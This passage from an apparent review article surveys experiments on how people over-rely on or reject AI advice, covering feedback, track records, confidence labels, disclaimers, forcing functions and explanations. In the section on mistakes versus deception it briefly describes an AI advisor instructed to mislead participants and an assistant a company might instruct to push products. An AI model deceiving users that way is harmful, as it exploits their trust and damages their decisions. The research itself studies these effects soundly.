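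Accountability could also increase overreliance, depending on which errors people expect to be blamed for. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study, for example, had legal worries. A doctor may find it harder to justify overruling a correct warning than ordering an unnecessary scan.

The experiments with small payments suggest that studies with no stakes somewhat exaggerate how carelessly people would follow an AI when something depended on the answer. But these experiments don't show how much more careful people would be with their savings or their health. If people overrely to save effort, a serious risk should have more effect than 20 cents, but if they overrely because they overestimate the AI, it may make little difference or even increase their reliance. Introzzi cites earlier research in which people gave outside advice more weight when the stakes were higher. This would make sense for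 someone with a worrying symptom and no medical knowledge, who can't check a diagnosis the way they can check the price of a bat and a ball.

Studies of more serious decisions don't fill this gap. People risked real money in the London investment experiments, but the researchers did not test whether the AI's advice was good. The doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases, so their mistakes could not hurt a patient.

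Outside the laboratory, people with a lot to lose can also protect themselves by asking someone else. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants looked for any.

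## Whether people learn that an assistant is unreliable

People who use the same assistant every day could learn from its mistakes how far to trust it, but only if they find out that an answer was wrong while they still remember relying on it, and recognise that the assistant was at fault. Someone who follows a chatbot's cooking time finds out at dinner whether it was right, but someone who follows its pension advice may not find out for 20 years. If a job application fails after a chatbot rewrote it, the applicant may never know whether the rewriting was to blame. Even when feedback is quick, people can draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Chong and colleagues' chess players did when they blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes.

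### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Early research suggested that people react too strongly to a machine's errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how past business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. One group saw the model's results on 15 students, another saw their own, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned $1.

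People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it predicted better than they did. Their own predictions were about 20% further from the truth, and betting on the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, people who saw both the model's results and a human's were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

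People became less confident in the model after seeing its results in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a human's results lowered their confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only about six. People who had seen the model's results expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. People's estimates of their own performance also fell by about half once they had seen their own results. The clearer mistake was in how they bet. Among people who expected the model to place more states exactly right than they would, those who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it (55%, compared with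 63% of those who had not).

These experiments also made people use the model for all of the predictions or none of them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. People who use a chatbot can always adjust its answers.

People reacted more mildly to a generative AI's errors in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents when one of the ten attempts had failed, 24 cents when three had failed and 21 cents when five had failed.

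Bids fell less than the tool's apparent value, from 27 cents in the first group to 21 in the last. A 50-cent prize is worth 45 cents with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples. But if that alone explained why the first group bid 27 cents instead of 45, the last group would have bid about 15 cents. With only ten examples to go on, though, people may reasonably have given some weight to what they already believed about AI. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

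### Five conversations, with and without feedback

In both of those studies, people could see every mistake. Shaw and Nave gave people feedback only together with payment, so they could not isolate the effect of feedback. Jones and colleagues tested that effect directly by varying how often an advisor was right and whether people found out if it was right.

After participants answered the 30 questions, the researchers chose five for each person to discuss with the advisor. The first four established the advisor's record. The person had felt very sure about all four but had been right about only two. The advisor argued for the right answer on all four questions, on two or on none. On the fifth question, it always argued against the person's answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct and told participants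 to think critically.

The four experiments differed in these ways:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The researchers chose it to give persuasion the best chance of working.
- Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback.
- In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one the student had been most confidently right about, so the advisor was always wrong. Average confidence was 95%.
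- In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback. They had been about 90% confident of their answer to the fifth question, and half of them had been right.

The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| | First four all right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
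| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4, AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People followed an AI with a bad record much less than one with a good record when they received feedback, but the record made no reliable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, the rate of following advice was 48% for the always-wrong advisor and 38% for the always-right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap, and the experiment could also have missed a modest tendency to follow the better advisor more.

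Some people would have changed their answer without any advice, because they had only been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen from each person's confidence in their first answer:

chance of switching without advice = (1 − confidence) / 2

By this formula, a person with no confidence switches half the time and a person who is certain never switches. It predicts a switching rate of about 40% for the fifth question in Experiment 1 and less than 3% in Experiment 3. The 61% in Experiment 1 is therefore only about 21 points above what chance would produce, whereas nearly all of the 48% in Experiment 3 reflects the advisor's influence. However, the formula is an assumption, and a group that answered the same questions twice without an advisor would have provided a better baseline.

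Even with feedback, people in Experiment 1 learned less than they could have. On a two-option question, someone who knows that an advisor is always wrong can choose the other answer. The share of people who switched answers when the always-wrong advisor disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35% over the first four questions. It rose to 61% on the fifth, where people had little confidence in their own answers. Across all three groups, the last conversation raised people's confidence from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

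People also relied heavily on the AI before it had a track record. On the first question of Experiment 4, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls when people see errors.

### Why people without feedback did not learn

In the experiments, people who got no feedback had very little to learn from. An advisor that was always right agreed with them on the two answers they had right and disagreed on the two they had wrong. An advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the advisor agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, on questions they felt sure about, so they could tell which kind they had only from the quality of its arguments.

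Jones and colleagues balanced the questions this way because earlier research had found that people judge advisors partly by whether the advisors agree with them. Agreement is probably a better guide in everyday life than in these experiments, where the questions were so tricky that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An accountant, for example, has better grounds for suspecting an assistant that keeps contradicting basic bookkeeping.

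Participants noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one, although nobody in this comparison received feedback. In Experiment 2, people also rated the always-right advisor as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who doubted a claim felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to decide that the advisor was unreliable.

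### Initial confidence and true claims

People who can't check an answer might still be protected if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the conversations in which the truth of an AI's claim did not depend on its track record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

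This advantage depended on how sure people had been. The researchers estimate that, among people who had been 50% confident, the AI persuaded 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right. At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. Higher confidence therefore reduced persuasion more among people who were right, but people are most likely to consult an assistant when they have little confidence. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they were slightly more accurate.

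Part of the advantage of true claims may have come from the AI conceding when it had to argue for false ones. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it was half as big as on day ten. The correct answer is day nine, and when GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model in the first three experiments, had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall advantage just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), though the link with confidence remains.

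### Hints and human advisors

Experiment 3 also tested whether a good record matters because people build a relationship with the AI as they talk. Some participants saw only a hint, a message stating that a particular answer was correct. Conversations changed people's answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for hints. With feedback, however, a good record also made people more likely to follow hints, and it multiplied the odds by a similar factor as in conversations. People may simply have learned whether the advisor's answers tended to be right, as they would with a weather forecast. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a good record increased the shift in people's confidence towards the advisor's answer by 37 percentage points in conversations and 18 with hints, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

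In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded people more often than human advisors did (83% versus 65% over all five questions). People followed an AI that had been right every time far more often than one that had been right half the time, but a human advisor's record made no significant difference.

Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a person or an AI, and those with a human advisor did no better than chance at guessing which they had, so this doesn't show that people trust a machine more than a person. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisors were other participants who had to defend an assigned answer to a difficult question. Their explanations may have been too weak for people to give them much credit for being right. An expert with a good record might do much better.

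### Mistake or deception

What people should learn from an error depends on its cause. If an assistant makes an honest mistake about physics, its advice on cooking may still be sound. If a company has instructed it to push certain products, people should doubt all its shopping advice, even claims that are technically true.

The always-wrong advisor in Experiment 1 had instructions to mislead people. At the end of the experiment, after feedback on all five conversations, participants rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. They knew it was unreliable but could not tell whether it was mistaken or following instructions. Five conversations gave them little evidence to decide, since a lie and a mistake can look the same. The consent form had told them that the study would involve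 some deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

### When advice gets worse and then recovers

An assistant's accuracy can also change while people are using it. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, on another day, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated fakes. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first third of the second session. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%. The paper describes feedback on accuracy only during practice.

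The researchers expected the bad period to make people better at rejecting wrong advice afterwards, but it did not. They measured performance with d′, a score for how well people tell two categories apart, where zero means guessing. The score fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 during the bad period, then returned to 2.0. For someone who favours neither category, these scores correspond to about 84%, 75% and 84% correct. Participants still used the advice afterwards, but no better than before.

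The paper contradicts itself about what happened to trust. Its abstract and a conference summary by Peters, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, report that people's trust rose and their distrust fell after the advice got worse. The paper's results section and discussion report the opposite, as does a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*, which quotes Peters. The signs of the coefficients in the paper's regression tables match the abstract. The study is therefore not good evidence that errors either raised or lowered trust. However, it consistently reports that the first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, had no clear effect on people's ratings.

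Peters and Scharlau also tested a warning. Before the session with advice, one group read that the AI could make errors, that human intuition was useful for spotting them, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The other group read that the AI generally did well despite some errors and that they should use its classifications.

The warning slightly reduced the benefit of the advice. Compared with working alone, d′ improved by 0.85 in the group that read the warning and 0.89 in the group that didn't. People who had read it gained a little less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed them about as much as it harmed the others. This tiny effect varied between the four versions of the experiment, and in one of them the results favoured the warning. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt the AI without helping them decide which answers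 to doubt, and these results are better evidence that it does little good than that it does harm.

### Fewer errors and less checking

A highly reliable assistant gives people few mistakes to learn from. If it is wrong once in 100 answers and a person checks one answer in ten at random, they will find an error about once in every 1,000 answers. A clean record can also be weak evidence of reliability. Someone who checks 20 answers has an 82% chance of finding no errors if the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and a 36% chance if it is wrong 5% of the time. Even 100 correct answers in a row only justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

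People also have less reason to check an assistant that is usually right. Lee's plant operators monitored a controller less often when they trusted it more. As a result, people who trust an assistant too much are less likely to discover their mistake.

In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, feedback protected people from an AI that was always wrong, but made them more likely to follow the first error of one that had always been right. When people had learned from feedback that the AI was right four times in a row, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of after the AI contradicted it. Without feedback, 38% did. The paper does not test this difference directly, but a 29-point gap between groups of about 50 people is unlikely to be due to chance. In Experiment 1, where people were unsure of their answers, an AI with a previously perfect record persuaded them with 96% of its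 false claims, though only 24 people faced this combination.

A less reliable assistant is not safer just because people check it more. Suppose one assistant is wrong on 10% of questions and its user catches half of the errors, while another is wrong on 1% and its user catches none. The first user is left with five wrong answers in 100, and the second with one, without the work of checking. Reduced checking is more dangerous when one error could be disastrous, or when the assistant is much worse at some tasks than at the ones that led the person to trust it. An assistant's track record can also go out of date when the model behind it is replaced. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

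When people check an assistant's answers, they don't necessarily check the incorrect ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's answers with no indication of its uncertainty were not significantly more likely to check incorrect answers than correct ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers used shortcuts too, assuming that an AI agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

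Such shortcuts can miss errors that have no outward sign. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who reviewed a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a hidden defect. When they missed a hidden defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that did not reveal the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

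Even visible failures don't always change people's behaviour. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a large experiment by Naito and Shirado in which people who treated an AI as an authority on what would happen gave up guaranteed rewards, and this effect persisted after the AI's predictions failed. Hidden errors may even increase trust in an assistant, because someone who misses a defect will probably count the job as another success.

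## Changes to the advice or the interface that have been tested

People seldom find out which of an assistant's answers were wrong, so designers have tried to help them while they are still deciding. Designers change what the assistant shows or what a person must do before accepting its answer. A useful change leads people to follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Reducing overreliance alone is easy, because it also falls when people ignore the assistant.

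Suppose a person and an assistant disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the assistant is right on 70. Suppose also that a warning halves how often the person follows wrong advice, but makes them reject more correct advice.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (70 questions) | 80%, so 56 correct | 50%, so 35 correct |
| Follows wrong advice (30 questions) | 60%, so 12 correct | 30%, so 21 correct |
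| Total correct | 68 | 56 |

The warning prevents nine errors and causes 21 new ones. A change like this raises accuracy only if:

share of advice that is wrong × fall in following it > share of advice that is right × fall in following it

Here, the 30-point drop in following wrong advice would offset a drop of about 13 points in following right advice. If the assistant were wrong in half of the disagreements, the same drop would offset one of 30 points. Several of the experiments below use an assistant that is wrong half the time, which makes caution look more valuable than it would be with a better assistant.

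### Showing how confident the AI is

In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, people did better with an AI whose stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when stated confidence is misleading. In the study, 184 adults attempted 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence label fitted the suggestion on eight puzzles (high when right or low when wrong), was misleading on seven (low when right or high when wrong), and was medium on the other five.

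Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones. With misleading labels, people more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice and more often kept a wrong answer despite right advice. The researchers scored each error so that 1 means people made it as often as they avoided it. Giving up a right answer scored 0.14 with fitting labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. Keeping a wrong answer scored 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

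People may simply have followed the labels, although Fregosi and colleagues describe this as an effect of calibration. Wrong advice with a high-confidence label counts as miscalibrated by definition, so anyone who accepts high-confidence advice and rejects the rest will produce this pattern. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show that calibrated labels are better than none. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), which could tempt a company to make its assistant sound more confident than it should.

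People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was correct and were immediately told whether they were right. Their judgements steadily improved with an AI that was overconfident, one that was underconfident, and even one that was less accurate when its confidence was higher. Even a score that matches the AI's accuracy may do some harm if people's own confidence drifts towards it, as seemed to happen in Li and colleagues' income-prediction experiment.

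### Conversational style and tools for checking

The way a chatbot talks can also affect how much people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested this with 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and what it offered for checking the claim: nothing, a small warning icon, an optional button, or a button that people had to press before continuing.

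*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article (McVerry, 2026), reports that people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. An icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of the people who had the option to check the information did so.

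People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, so comparing them with those who didn't probably exaggerates the benefit of the optional button. Because the assistant never gave true information, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true claims from false ones. It also measured what people believed rather than what they would do about their health.

*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as plant biodiversity and man-eating animals, with a chatbot that was right on three. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. For the others, the same answers began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional language. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

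With the warm chatbot, people had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030) and about 1.9 times the odds of agreeing with a right one (p = 0.057). Warmth had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. The paper concludes that warmth increases overreliance, but warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which would help them if it were usually right.

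Longer answers may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the experiment with the warm chatbot, people could also search the web, but those who visited more websites were not more accurate. This may be because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no difference to how likely people were to do so. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they chose to do so and may have differed from the rest in other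 ways.

People who felt familiar with a topic agreed with wrong answers more often, while those who knew more about chatbots were more often correct when the chatbot was wrong. With the Dining Guru, by contrast, players who felt familiar with the game followed advice less. However, the chatbot users rated their familiarity after answering, so a convincing wrong answer may have made the topic feel familiar.

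### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to a language model's advice. They asked 400 online workers to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be good or bad.

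A control group saw an answer with a short explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument that didn't state which option it supported or, for the jars, a calculation without its last step.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer. Advice counts as unhelpful if switching to it could not improve their answer.

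| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer improved both figures. Its effect on the ratio between them was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task. The result is promising but could easily be due to chance.

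Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people followed unhelpful advice. They also seem to have reduced how often people followed helpful advice, although this fall was not statistically significant. If the highlighting figures are accurate, highlighting would do more harm than good when the assistant is reliable. In 100 disagreements where the assistant was right 80 times, people would follow about 11 fewer right answers and only about four fewer wrong ones.

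None of the three changes significantly affected people's final accuracy, partly because nearly two thirds of first answers to the LSAT questions were wrong. Rejecting wrong advice doesn't improve accuracy if the person keeps a different wrong answer. With the jars, leaving out the last step cut the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, apparently because some people decided that using the advice wasn't worth doing the arithmetic themselves.

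The disclaimer added hardly any time. People spent nearly twice as long on implicit advice about the jars as the control group spent on ordinary advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Highlighting also took longer, and people who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful and said it made them less confident.

A disclaimer may work less well outside an experiment. Participants saw it on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. People also can't use such a warning to work out which answers to doubt. The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment had the same weakness.

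### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people's quick judgements so that they think more carefully. Doctors, for example, use checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice with 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar.

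One group worked without an AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Of the other three groups, one had to press a button to see the suggestions, one had to choose their own answer first, and one had to wait 30 seconds.

These three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestions immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, the designs helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who got less enjoyment from thinking opened the chatbot more often, so the designs may help least the people who need them most.

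Requiring people to answer before they see the advice does not by itself keep them from following bad advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and they still followed much of the unhelpful advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who answered first accepted more wrong advice than those who did not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies the idea in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

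### Stepping in when trust is very high or very low

An assistant could interrupt people only when they seem likely to misjudge its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

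The doctors' trust strongly predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a person's trust rating was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. They tested each change separately, with groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. People with low trust rejected right advice less often when they saw supporting explanations, and people with high trust followed wrong advice less often when they saw counterarguments. Both changes improved accuracy and lowered the sum of the two error rates, so any rise in one error rate was smaller than the fall in the other.

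The researchers repeated the test for laypeople using a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. The table covers only cases where the person and the model disagreed.

| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

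Explanations were less useful when the AI always gave them, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice also reduced their errors. But showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice did not help. People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the delay may account for some of the explanation's effect.

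These are some of the best results for any change to the interface, but the comparisons are not fully randomized. The changes could raise or lower trust, so the people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in another. The method also depends on people rating their trust after every answer, which few would do in daily life. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers and outcomes instead, but even their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings and were poor at detecting very high or low trust.

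High trust is sometimes justified. If an assistant is much more accurate than its user, interrupting the user whenever trust is high could waste time and make them reject good advice.

### Helping people judge their own answers

The changes so far try to improve people's judgement of the assistant, but they also need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this. They measured how poorly people's confidence matched their accuracy by grouping answers with similar confidence ratings:

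calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose someone gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the error, weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

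The researchers tested three methods on people working without an AI. One asked people to consider the opposite of their answer, another asked them to think of their answer as a bet, and the third gave them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved the match. But people found considering the opposite more complicated and mentally demanding, and liked it less.

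In another experiment, people used an AI's advice either with or without help judging how confident to be in their own judgment. Those who received help rejected correct advice less often and made better decisions overall, but they followed wrong advice as often as the others did. Most warnings have the opposite effect. The result makes sense if people were mainly overconfident, because knowing better how accurate they are doesn't help them spot the assistant's mistakes.

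The tutorial that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave people on logic questions had no such benefit. Ma and colleagues point out that it corrected people's view of their overall ability at the task, whereas deciding whether to take a piece of advice requires judging one answer at a time.

### Matching the support to the task

After their small study of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues ran two larger experiments on which kind of support works best. In the first, 100 students each solved ten of these puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer. Of those four, one saw only the answer, and the others also saw a written explanation from a language model, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability the AI gave each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

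Students working alone got 24.6% right. The groups with an AI got 53.5% to 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them, so nearly all of the benefit came from the answer itself. When the AI was wrong, students found the right answer 37.5% of the time with probabilities and 16.2% with written explanations, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across the four groups). Students found the probabilities clearest.

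The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any of the groups, if the AI's answer had been final whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next and the student's answer had been used otherwise. This resembles the gain Agarwal and colleagues found from dividing fact-checking between people and an AI, but here no students worked under the rule.

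In the second experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was again right on six.

| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

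The language model's explanations reduced both kinds of error, and students who read them did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The students also rated these explanations the clearest. The probabilities helped little, likely because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, because people can compare the explanation with the text of the question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) fits this idea. It found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The explanations may also have helped the students understand the questions, since the researchers recruited them in Israel and required adequate English but did not test it. An explanation that clearly restates a difficult passage could help even when its conclusion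 is wrong.

The large gain needs to be replicated, since each group had only 20 students. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show that the type of task made the explanations useful. Even with the best explanations, students gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong.
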